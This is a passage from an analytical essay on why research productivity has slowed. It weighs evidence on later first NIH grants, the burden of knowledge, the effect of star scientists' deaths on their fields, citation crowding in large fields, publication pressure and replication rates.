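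The average age for all these awards fell from 43.9 in 2024 to 43.1 in 2025, probably because the number of older first-time winners fell more sharply, not because scientists were getting grants sooner. NIH had started paying for more of its multi-year grants in full at the outset, so it could afford fewer of them, and the number of first-time winners dropped from 2,254 to 1,735. Separate figures from NIH (2026) show that awards fell by a fifth among newcomers within ten years of finishing their training, and by a third among those past ten years.

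### The burden of knowledge

The leading explanation that doesn't blame institutions is the burden of knowledge. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) makes the length of training depend on how far away the frontier of knowledge is and how much of it the researcher wants to master:

years of training = breadth × distance to the frontier

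Suppose learning everything in a field takes 20 years, and students master half of it in 10. A generation later, learning everything takes 40 years. Students could still master half by training for 20 years, or they could train for 10 and master only a quarter. Most would probably compromise, for example by training for 12 years and mastering 30 percent. They would then start their careers later and know a smaller share of the field, so teams would grow, because a project that one person could once handle would need two.

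Jones also models when a student should stop training. Another year makes all later research more productive, but it uses up a year in which the student could have been doing research. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

f′(E) × G = f(E) × g

Here f(E) is how productive a researcher is after E years of training, and f′(E) is how much another year would add. The researcher's natural ability is g this year and totals G over the rest of their career. As the frontier moves away, researchers are less productive after the same amount of training and gain more from another year, so they train for longer.

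A late start alone is weak evidence for this model, since many things could delay a career. It is stronger evidence if researchers also specialize more despite training for longer, because that suggests they have more to learn before reaching the frontier. Jones tested this on ordinary inventors, using US patents from 1975 to 2000. The age at first patent was rising at a rate of six years per century, teams were growing by more than 10 percent per decade, and inventors had become less likely to switch fields between patents. A shortage of jobs could delay a first patent, but it wouldn't obviously make inventors specialize more. The test isn't conclusive, though, because employers and funders who prefer proven specialists might have that effect.

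### Great discoveries at later ages

For a second test, Jones recorded how old Nobel Prize winners in science and economics, and 286 inventors from histories of technology, were when they did their key work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Using census data for the Americans in the sample, Jones attributed about 40 percent of the increase to an older population, in which older people make more of the discoveries, and 60 percent to changes in careers. The typical age at which these people became active in research rose from 23 to 31, and they did not make up for the later start by producing more later in life.

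The world wars provided a natural experiment. Future laureates who were between their first and graduate degrees when war broke out finished their doctorates about two years late. The Second World War also delayed their great discoveries by two to three years, though the First World War had little effect on when discoveries were made. This is good evidence that people can't skip training, but it doesn't show that they need more of it than before.

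Physics is better evidence. The age at which physicists made their great achievements fell early in the twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s, and then rose. Quantum mechanics was overturning older theory in those years, so a young physicist had less to learn before reaching the frontier. Academic rules don't easily explain why this age fell in physics while it rose in other fields.

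Jones also considers an institutional explanation, that research has become more expensive and scientists train for longer to build the reputation they need for grants. He replies that prize-winning economists also got older, although they rarely need large grants. This is evidence against the explanation based on grants, but economists still need jobs and tenure. The laureates' age at their highest degree rose by only about four years over the century, which is half of the eight-year delay in starting research. The other half came after the degree, when academic employers have more influence.

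Jones estimates that the late start cut innovators' lifetime potential by 30 percent, and says this explains nearly half of a 70 percent fall in output per researcher over the century. But losses multiply, so the share should be calculated as a ratio of logarithms, which gives about 30 percent instead of nearly half. Restoring the lost potential would raise output by a factor of 1.43. That would offset about seven years of decline, or 10 percent of the 41-fold fall since the 1930s, also on a logarithmic scale.

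### The wait after the PhD

The burden of knowledge fits the slow trend over a century better than it fits the rise at NIH. At Jones's rate of eight years per century, the age at first grant would have risen by a little over two years between 1980 and 2008. It rose by six, then nearly stopped rising, even though the amount scientists had to learn kept growing. That leaves nearly four of the six years to other causes, though the comparison is rough because Jones studied great innovators and knowledge in biology may have grown unusually fast.

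Antman, Gorelik and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, found where the delay arose at the largest of NIH's institutes. Between 1990 and 2016, the median time from a PhD to a first R01 doubled from 6 years to 12, while the age at which people got the PhD rose only slightly. About two thirds of the extra time came before scientists first applied. Some of it may have been useful training, because postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who work in a senior scientist's laboratory after the PhD, are still learning. There are also at least four institutional explanations, and each predicts something that the burden of knowledge doesn't:

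| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| A queue of postdocs | The wait for a first job grows after funding surges |
| Demands for preliminary data | Scientists get grants sooner from funders that don't ask for data |
| The end of mandatory retirement | The delay grows after 1994 in the United States, but not in countries that kept a retirement age |
| Advantages for incumbents | Established scientists win most of any sudden increase in money |

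A queue for permanent jobs fits the evidence best. Research grants pay for students and postdocs but create few permanent jobs, so a funding boom can train far more scientists than universities later hire to run laboratories. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and the wait for a first grant levelled off from about 2005, soon after the boom ended. Antman and colleagues found that the boom mainly helped people who already had independent positions. The number of award holders aged 45 to 64 rose sharply, while younger scientists' share shrank.

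There is little evidence on how much the need for preliminary data delays first grants. Kratsios complains that young scientists must collect data for a project before they can get the money to do it. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how long collecting the data takes. Application rules do affect young scientists more than others. NIH relaxed its limit on resubmitting rejected proposals in 2014, and in less than a year applications from junior investigators rose by more than 40 percent, according to an NIH official interviewed by The Translational Scientist.

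More competition could explain the third of the six-year delay that came between the first application and the first award. The success rate for R01 applications at the National Cancer Institute fell from 26 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2016. If every application has the same chance, the average number needed to get a grant doubles from about four to about eight. A scientist who submits two a year would then wait two years longer, which happens to match that third of the delay.

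The end of mandatory retirement can explain only part of the delay. American universities could make professors retire at 70 until 1994, but the age at first grant had been rising since at least 1980. The number of the cancer institute's award holders aged 65 or over has grown about sixfold since 1994, but they still make up only 10 percent of the total. Later retirement and the aging of the unusually large baby boom generation help explain why the average age of *all* principal investigators rose so much, which makes that average a poor measure of how long newcomers wait.

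Incumbents benefited from the budget boom. In Research Professional News' *Top researchers—often old, white and male—gain most from budget shifts*, Michael Lauer, then head of grants at NIH, explains that well-funded scientists can quickly produce competitive proposals when new money appears, while newcomers can't. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) found that inequality between scientists began to worsen during the budget doubling and has since eased a little. But panels at the cancer institute don't seem to have favored older applicants. Antman and colleagues found that all age groups had similar funding rates in each of the four years they checked between 1990 and 2016. Older scientists won more grants because more of them applied. The number of applicants aged 65 to 69 increased eightfold, while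 the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat. Those rates cover only people who applied, so incumbents may still have an advantage in getting and keeping a laboratory to apply from.

### Do older scientists do different work?

A late start does more damage if scientists do their boldest work when young. Data on this are easy to misread because three different effects can look alike. An age effect is a change in the same person over time. A cohort effect is a difference between generations, perhaps because they learned different methods. A selection effect occurs if bold young scientists often fail and leave research, so the older ones who remain look cautious even if none of them has changed.

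Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, reduced the selection problem by following 1.1 million scientists who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the papers they cited rose by about a month for each year of their careers, from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. The pattern held in different historical periods, so it probably isn't just a cohort effect. Fields with more long-serving scientists also took up new topics more slowly. Cui and colleagues say they can't identify the cause, but a field's ageing came before its slowdown more often than after it.

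Citing older papers isn't the same as doing worse science. In May 2026, *Science* published a larger study by the same researchers and Yiling Lin, covering 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that scientists made more unusual combinations of earlier ideas as their careers went on, but their work became less likely to displace what came before. A funder that wants novel combinations might therefore do better with older scientists.

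The finding about displacement relies on the disruption index. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* reports that Iraq and Nigeria are the most disruptive countries on this index, with more than half of their papers scoring above zero. In China the figure is 27 percent, even though the average scientist in all three countries has been publishing for between five and six years. The index is probably picking up something other than innovation, such as local citation habits. Average scores have also fallen over the decades, so a scientist's later papers will tend to score lower than earlier ones unless researchers compare each paper with others from the same year.

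The *Science* study also compared American and British papers to see what happened after the United States ended mandatory retirement. American papers came to cite older work than British ones, but only by about 0.3 years, and the difference was statistically clear only in 1998 and 1999. The age of cited papers has been rising in both countries for decades. The comparison is very weak support for bringing back mandatory retirement.

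Jones's data suggest that the peak age for great discoveries was around 30 in 1900 and nearly 40 in 2000. If so, many biomedical scientists get their first major grant just after their peak. But the peak moved because careers started later, so its timing may partly reflect when scientists become free to follow their own ideas. If biomedical scientists got that grant at 36, their peak might come earlier.

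### Helping newcomers

NIH has tried for years to favor new investigators. It added a box to the R01 grant application form so that reviewers could identify them. In a pilot round, new investigators succeeded about as often as established applicants, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. In 2009 NIH began giving special consideration to "early-stage investigators", who are within ten years of finishing their training and have never had a major NIH grant. It now reviews their applications separately from those of established scientists.

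In 2017 NIH announced that it would cap each scientist's funding at the equivalent of three R01 grants. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return on investments from taxpayers* reports that the cap would have freed money for about 1,600 awards, but NIH cancelled the plan a month later. Senior scientists had criticised the plan, according to The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers*. NIH replaced the cap with a programme to fund more early-career and mid-career scientists, which did not cap funding for the largest laboratories.

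These schemes probably help the people who qualify. In 2025, 18.9 percent of early-stage applicants won an R01 or equivalent grant, close to the 19.6 percent for established scientists. Among newcomers past the ten-year limit, 10 percent succeeded. The gap may overstate the benefit, because applicants still without a grant after ten years may have weaker proposals. Comparing applicants in their ninth and eleventh years would be a better test.

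There is less evidence that the schemes made scientists independent sooner. Antman and colleagues credit the 2009 policy with stopping the rise in waiting times, but in their data the rise slowed from about 2005. The number of first-time winners grew from 1,523 in 2015 to 2,243 in 2020, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*, yet their average age in 2021 was still 43. NIH seems to have given more people a first grant without giving it to them earlier. The ten-year limit also excludes many of the people who waited longest. At the cancer institute, the share of new investigators with PhDs who got their first grant within ten years of the degree fell from 65 percent in 1996 to 2002 to 46 percent in 2010 to 2016.

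A first grant doesn't guarantee a career either. Of the scientists who got their first R01 from the cancer institute in 1992, 41 percent held one from the institute six years later, compared with 26 percent of those who got their first in 2007. The success rate for R01-type applications has since fallen, from 21.6 percent in 2023 to 13 percent in 2025 (NIH, 2026). Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, surveyed 1,904 scientists with NIH early-career awards, and 18 percent said they were much less likely to stay in research than a year before. Any who leave before winning an R01 won't appear in NIH's figures for age at first grant.

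### A 35-year career that starts six years late

Suppose a scientist would have run a laboratory for 35 years, from age 36 to 71, but now starts at 42 and still retires at 71. That leaves 29 years, a loss of 17 percent. Restoring the six years would raise lifetime output by a factor of 35 / 29, or 1.21. The result depends heavily on what the scientist does while waiting, and on when the career ends:

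| Assumption | k | Years gained | Share of the 41-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six years of waiting produce nothing | 1.21 | 4 | 5% |
| The same, and those years would have been half as productive again as later ones | 1.31 | 5 | 7% |
| Research done while waiting is worth half as much as independent research | 1.09 | 2 | 2% |
| The same, but institutions cause only four of the six years | 1.06 | 1 | 2% |
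| The scientist retires six years later and is just as productive at the end | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows understate what postdocs contribute, since postdocs do much of the laboratory work in biomedicine. The third and fourth rows are more realistic, though the value of one half is a guess. If the extra training also makes scientists better at research later, the loss is even smaller.

None of the rows includes the work of the scientist who is usually running a laboratory in the meantime. If universities and funders can support only a fixed number of laboratories, a 38-year-old has to wait because an older scientist has one of them, and the loss is only the difference between what the two would have produced there. If younger scientists would produce a fifth more, giving them a sixth of all laboratories would raise total output by about 3 percent, which offsets around seven months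 of the decline in research productivity.

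## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

A senior scientist who keeps a laboratory may also influence what everyone else in the field works on. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die, rather than change their minds, and a new generation grows up familiar with the ideas. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". Kratsios admits that this version is a misquotation but calls it well documented. If Planck was right, an ageing research workforce could slow the spread of good ideas as well as delay young scientists' first grants.

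Between 1978 and 1995, several researchers tested whether older scientists take longer to accept a new theory. They found little support for Planck's claim that new theories win acceptance as their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggest this is because scientific revolutions are rare, and resisting one once it arrives does a scientist too much harm. Established figures may have more influence over routine research, where no single result settles an argument.

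They therefore looked at what happens to a field after its leader dies. If leaders hold fields back, people who had stayed away should enter the field with ideas the leader hadn't used, and some of their work should prove important. All fields change over time, so the test also needs a comparison with similar fields whose leaders lived.

### 452 deaths

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Each met at least one of eight criteria, including very high NIH funding, high citation counts, membership of a national academy or an early-career prize. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41 percent died suddenly. Scientists who expect to die can arrange a succession, but the main results held for both groups.

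Defining a field was harder, because the researchers wanted to measure citations and co-authorship and so couldn't also use them to draw the boundaries. Instead, they used the "related articles" tool in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, which compares titles, abstracts and subject terms. The head of a biomedical laboratory is normally listed as a paper's last author, so they took every paper from a star's final five years that listed the star last. Each of these papers defined a subfield made up of the articles most similar to it.

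Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. One of the papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, which averaged 76 articles each at the time of the star's death. A "field" in this study is therefore much narrower than even yeast genetics.

For comparison, the researchers searched the same journal and year for papers with about as many authors and citations, written by living stars of similar age. The yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. Across all the papers, the search produced 31,142 comparison subfields. Activity in the two groups of subfields followed similar paths before the deaths.

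After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. NIH grants shifted in the same way. The paper counts leave out the star's own papers. Collaborators wrote only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance.

Even the 8.6 percent rise is only relative. In the raw averages, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but more slowly where the star had died.

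The change was much larger among highly cited papers:

| Citation rank among all papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes could be due to chance. The last has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 61 percent. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent rose by 38 percent, but their total number of papers rose by only 8.6 percent, so the share of their papers that reached the top 1 percent grew by just over a quarter.

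The growth came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but with ideas from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited some of it didn't rise. Papers that never cited the star increased by 16 percent, twice the increase in papers that cited the star. The new work also drew on more recent research.

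These results support only part of Planck's claim, though *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) describes them as confirming it. The newcomers were mostly experienced scientists from other subfields, not a new generation. Azoulay and colleagues checked the newcomers' papers with the disruption index and found no sign that they overturned earlier work.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that old scientists are the obstacle, though Kratsios cites it as evidence of his "incumbency tax" straight after complaining about the rising age of investigators. A retirement age of 70 wouldn't have affected the 85 percent of stars who died before reaching it.

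### What kept the outsiders away

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. The count of editors may be too low, because the researchers inferred it from published editorials, and a spot check of 50 stars who had written none found one editor. But even a dozen editors couldn't explain an effect across thousands of subfields. These data wouldn't show whether stars rejected rivals' papers as anonymous reviewers.

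A second possibility is that outsiders didn't want to compete with a famous scientist. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 18 percent after the deaths of the better-funded half of the stars, compared with 1 percent for the other half. Dividing the stars by citations or number of papers gives a smaller gap in the same direction. But Azoulay and colleagues report in an appendix that the rise was only 3 percent for members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, who should have been the most intimidating. This estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 14 percent.

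The subfields that grew most after a star's death were those where the star had been losing momentum. This fits deterrence better than another explanation, that outsiders had sensibly stayed away. If a brilliant laboratory is about to solve a problem, other people should probably work on something else and move in only if the laboratory closes. In that case, we would expect the most growth where the star's work had been going best.

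The star's friends seem to matter too. The researchers took the subfields of the more highly cited stars and divided them according to how closed they looked:

| How the researchers divided the subfields | Growth in the less closed group | Growth in the more closed group |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references that stay inside the subfield | 17% | 10% |
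| How tightly its co-authors form cliques | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

All six differences are in the same direction, but the first three aren't statistically significant. Few stars had collaborators on NIH panels, so the true change behind the negative figure for those panels could easily be a small rise. These are also only correlations, and outsiders may stay away from a closely connected subfield either because its members keep them out or because its problems need skills that only its members have.

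Azoulay told Lab Manager that tightly connected colleagues can make it harder for outsiders to have an impact, even if nobody intends to block them. He added that the chance to set a field's agenda helps motivate scientists to do extraordinary work. A reform that removed this reward could therefore prevent some discoveries. Close control may also help a young subfield agree on methods and build on its own results. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published article, they omit that judgement and decline to draw policy conclusions.

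### New work or moved work?

The newcomers wrote more in the dead scientist's subfield and less elsewhere, without increasing their total output of papers or grants. Whether science gained depends on what they would have written if the scientist had lived, which nobody can observe.

We can at least put limits on the gain. Suppose every subfield has a star like these, and a reform could bring in the outsiders without losing the star's own work. If we assume, most generously, that 38 percent more top papers means 38 percent more useful output, the reform would offset six years of decline in research productivity, or 9 percent of the 41-fold fall. If the newcomers would otherwise have written ordinary papers in other subfields, those subfields lose some top papers, and the net gain drops to about 29 percent, which offsets a little under five years. If they would have done equally good work in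 other subfields, the gain is zero.

Even the middle figure is probably too high. It leaves out the fall in collaborators' output, and it depends on every subfield gaining outsiders at once, even though a scientist who enters one has to spend less time on another. Opening up every subfield wouldn't create more scientists, but it might still help by letting them move to the problems where their ideas are most useful.

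The study doesn't help much with the test of timing, because its main estimates combine deaths over 28 years and can't show whether stars have become harder to challenge. Famous scientists also had loyal students in the 1930s.

Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. In fields that need scarce and expensive equipment, the rules for using it probably favor insiders when a leader dies. In fields where people work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may have an easier time. The effect was about the same size in subfields with many clinical trials, biomedicine's closest equivalent to big science, but those made up only a tenth of the sample. Nobody knows whether the result applies to companies, where most American research takes place.

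Later work hasn't settled this. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the same subfields and treats the effect of a star's death as established, so it is not an independent replication. Azoulay and colleagues have made their data public, so others can check the calculations, but an independent replication would need data on different deaths. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning in AI, favors a different version of Planck's principle, in which resistance often comes from incumbents' position and influence, not just their age. That is compatible with the small effect for older stars.

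### When a field has too many papers

New ideas can also fail to spread when no individual is blocking them. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects and found that as a subject publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous.

In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share that went to the less-cited half of papers fell from 44 percent to just over 20 percent. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers keep their citations from one year to the next, while papers just outside the top 1 percent lose about 17 percent of theirs each year.

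New papers in large fields are less likely to join this established group, and those that do tend to join quickly. When a field published 1,000 papers a year, a successful new paper typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1 percent, as readers gradually found it through other people's references. At 100,000 papers a year, it took less than a year. Chu and Evans also report that a smaller proportion of papers are disruptive in large fields, but this finding relies on the disputed disruption index, so the citation shares are better evidence.

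They also tracked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rises from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000, where 1 would mean that the order never changes. Part of this rise may be statistical, because larger citation counts can by themselves make a ranking more stable. Luck will often reverse the order of two papers that typically get five and six citations a year, but almost never the order of two that get 500 and 600.

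A famous paper doesn't necessarily hold a field back, either. Since 1982 the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 description of a method for measuring protein. Thousands of scientists cite it because they use the method, and Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call the field stagnant.

They offer two explanations for the pattern, both about attention. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand new papers by relating them to well-known ones, so authors cite the well-known ones to show where their work belongs. And when too many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for readers before any can spread. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal account by an immunologist with over fifty years in the field, also blames information overload.

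Scientists seem to change their citation habits as the literature grows, whatever generation they belong to. In a supplement on electrical engineering, Chu and Evans found that a field's current size affected what a scientist cited 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the scientist joined. When the field grew tenfold, the same author became about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 1 percent. If an old guard were defending the papers it grew up with, the field's size at entry should have had a strong effect. The result supports limited attention over generational loyalty as the explanation, though it doesn't rule out pressure from reviewers who expect to see the famous papers cited.

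Crowding fits the timing of the slowdown better than star scientists do, because the literature has kept growing. Sobkowicz cites an estimate of about 5 percent a year since 1945, which means tenfold growth every 47 years. But after accounting for the calendar year and differences between subjects, Chu and Evans found that tenfold growth raises the correlation between one year's top 50 and the next by only 0.09. The passage of 15 years has about the same effect, so over 47 years time would add about 0.28, three times as much as growth. The effect of time could reflect almost anything, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out that fields have matured because their founders got the main ideas right.

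## Publication pressure and research that does not replicate

The literature keeps growing partly because universities and funders reward scientists for publishing. Publication pressure is a more plausible cause of the slowdown than most because it exists across countries, and research productivity has fallen in Germany as well as the United States. Critics say the pressure encourages quick, unreliable studies and steers scientists towards topics that are already popular.

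*SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (Shaw, Maher and Webster, 2026) describes how publication pressure reinforces itself in software engineering research. Employers use paper counts to choose between applicants, so new PhDs submit more papers. Academics then spend more time reviewing and have less time to judge the quality of anyone's work, so they count papers instead. A new PhD now needs about ten good papers to get a good academic interview.

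### How poor methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that poor methods can take over a field even if every scientist in it is honest and none of them knows the methods are bad. A laboratory that uses small samples and loose statistics finishes its studies sooner and gets more positive results, which journals prefer. Its students leave with longer publication lists, win more jobs, and teach the same methods to their own students.

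To check the logic, they simulated 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. Effort slows a laboratory down but protects it from false positives, meaning results that seem to show an effect where there is none:

chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 × log10(e)

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

W is power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The laboratories start with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, which gives a false positive rate of 5 percent. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

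After each time step, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most credit from publishing. The copy inherits its parent's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change. Over many generations effort falls to the minimum. The formulas give these figures for one laboratory over 1,000 time steps:

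| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 1,000 |
| True positive results | 50 | 80 |
| False positive results | 28 | 600 |
| Papers published | 78 | 680 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers. It also makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses and the model assumes that low effort doesn't reduce statistical power. But its readers are worse off, because the share of its papers they can rely on falls from nearly two in three to about one in eight. The model therefore predicts no drop in discoveries, but it does predict that scientists will struggle to tell which published findings are real.

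Replication, the obvious remedy, means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. In the model in the published version of *The natural selection of bad science*, a laboratory loses 100 times the credit it got for publishing a finding if that finding fails to replicate. Laboratories' effort still falls to the minimum when half of all studies are replications, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories always escape a check, and these have the most papers.

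Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues tested Smaldino and McElreath's model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). Kohrt rebuilt it from the written description, before seeing the original code, and got the same main result. But one graph didn't match, because an error in the original code had stopped laboratories from acting on their own preference for replication. Without the error, laboratories switch almost entirely to replication and later abandon it. Replications always get published, for half the credit of a new finding, while at first a new hypothesis gives a positive result only one time in eight. Once effort has collapsed, new hypotheses give positive results, true or false, two times in three, so testing them earns more credit on average than replication. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction, and their conclusion stands.

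The simulation shows that the argument is consistent. It can't show that real laboratories behave this way.

### Longer lists of papers, the same output

If the model describes real science, the scientists who survive the competition should publish more and more papers. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that they do. Junior evolutionary biologists hired in 2005 by the CNRS, France's national research centre, had published an average of 12.5 papers, while those hired in 2013 had published an average of 22.

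Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that ten people who write a paper together can each add it to their CVs. The main analysis covers 90,735 scientists at Western institutions who started publishing between 1996 and 2015, and follows each for ten years. Leibel divides the credit for every paper among its authors, giving the most to the first author and the second most to the last. On a paper with three authors, the first gets 61 percent, the last 28 percent and the middle one 11 percent.

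| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after sharing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

These changes are differences between people who started in 1996–1999 and those who started in 2011–2014. When Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, using different databases and rules for sharing credit, the rise in chemistry disappeared and only the fall in the life sciences remained. An earlier study that Leibel cites, of scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, found no increase either.

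This removes the most popular evidence for the theory. Growing teams explain the whole increase in the length of CVs, so longer CVs don't show that scientists are rushing out more work. This doesn't refute the theory, though, because Leibel counted papers without measuring their quality, and left out the social sciences, physics and mathematics. Smaldino and McElreath were mainly concerned with fields like psychology, and another study did find rising output in leading American sociology departments after allowing for co-authors.

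Flat output would also fit the model if effort had already reached its minimum before 1996. But then the harm from publication pressure would have been constant since that time, so it couldn't explain why research productivity has kept falling.

### The chance that a positive finding is true

The share of false papers in a field depends on more than how careful its scientists are. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the chance that a positive finding is true:

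chance = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

R is the number of true hypotheses that scientists test for each false one, and α is the false positive rate, usually 5 percent. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses and 100 are true, so R is 100 / 900. With 80 percent power, scientists detect 80 of the true ones. They also get false positives on 5 percent of the 900 false ones, or 45. A positive finding therefore has an 80 / 125, or 64 percent, chance of being true.

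Ioannidis then adds bias, the proportion of would-be negative results that become positive because of how scientists analyse or report them. If bias turns a tenth of the negatives into positives, the field gets 82 true positives and about 130 false ones, and the chance that a positive result is true falls to 39 percent. Low power also reduces this chance, to 35 percent when power is 24 percent and there is no bias.

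The formula is simple probability, and the dispute is about the numbers that go into it. In a reply, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they call the argument partly circular, because the model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence and assuming weak evidence leads to the result that most findings are false. In the example, where a tenth of negatives turn positive, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by less than seven, however large the study or strong the effect. Other critics, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, object to Ioannidis's pessimistic assumptions about how many hypotheses are true to begin with. Nobody can observe that number, so the only way to find out how many findings hold up is to repeat the studies.

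### How often studies replicate

The Open Science Collaboration made replication famous in 2015 with its project to repeat 100 psychology studies. Its members got a statistically significant result in the original direction for a little over a third of them.

The largest recent effort in the social sciences is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), its researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They counted a replication as successful if the result was significant and followed the original pattern:

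| Field | Papers tested | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |
| All | 164 | 49% |

The differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Psychology, which took most of the criticism after 2015, does about as well as the others.

The choice of measure affects the replication rate much more than the field does. The SCORE team tried 13 definitions of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The team designed its studies to detect effects of the original size, so some failed replications may reflect real effects that are smaller than first reported. A typical replication had 545 participants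 or other units, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time.

There is less evidence for biology, which matters more for the slowdown. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated experiments from a random sample of Brazilian life science papers, using three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The coordinators told eLife, in the interview *Reproducibility*, that they had planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments but ended up with 97 valid replications of 47. In their first preprint, the success rate ranged from 15 to 45 percent across five criteria.

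The laboratories didn't know the original results and had no reason to prefer any particular answer, yet their own results varied widely. The coordinators conclude that part of the problem is the technical difficulty of the experiments, though they had expected to find mostly the kind of selective reporting discussed in psychology. If they are right, some failures to replicate should be attributed to intrinsic difficulty, because experiments on cells and mice would be just as unpredictable without pressure to publish.

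A low replication rate isn't always a bad sign. A field that tests unlikely ideas will publish more false findings than one that tests safe ideas, but it may still make more important discoveries. The SCORE team points out that nobody knows what the best replication rate would be.

### The 85 percent and the $28 billion

Two figures often stand in for the cost of unreliable research. The first is that 85 percent of biomedical research is wasted, and it comes from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, explain the arithmetic. About half of studies never appear in full. About half of those that do appear have reports too incomplete to use. About half of studies have avoidable flaws in their design. So:

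0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Only 12.5 percent of studies pass all three tests, which leaves 87.5 percent, rounded down to 85. The world spends about $200 billion a year on health research, so $170 billion of that would be wasted.

If 85 percent of research output really disappeared this way, ending the waste would raise output by a factor of 6.7. That would offset 36 years of decline in research productivity and account for half of the 41-fold fall, far more than any other cause considered so far.

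The estimate changes little if the three problems overlap, which is a common objection to it. Glasziou and Chalmers measured reporting only among published studies, so the figure already accounts for overlap between non-publication and poor reporting. Even if every published and usable study also had a good design, the total waste would be 75 percent.

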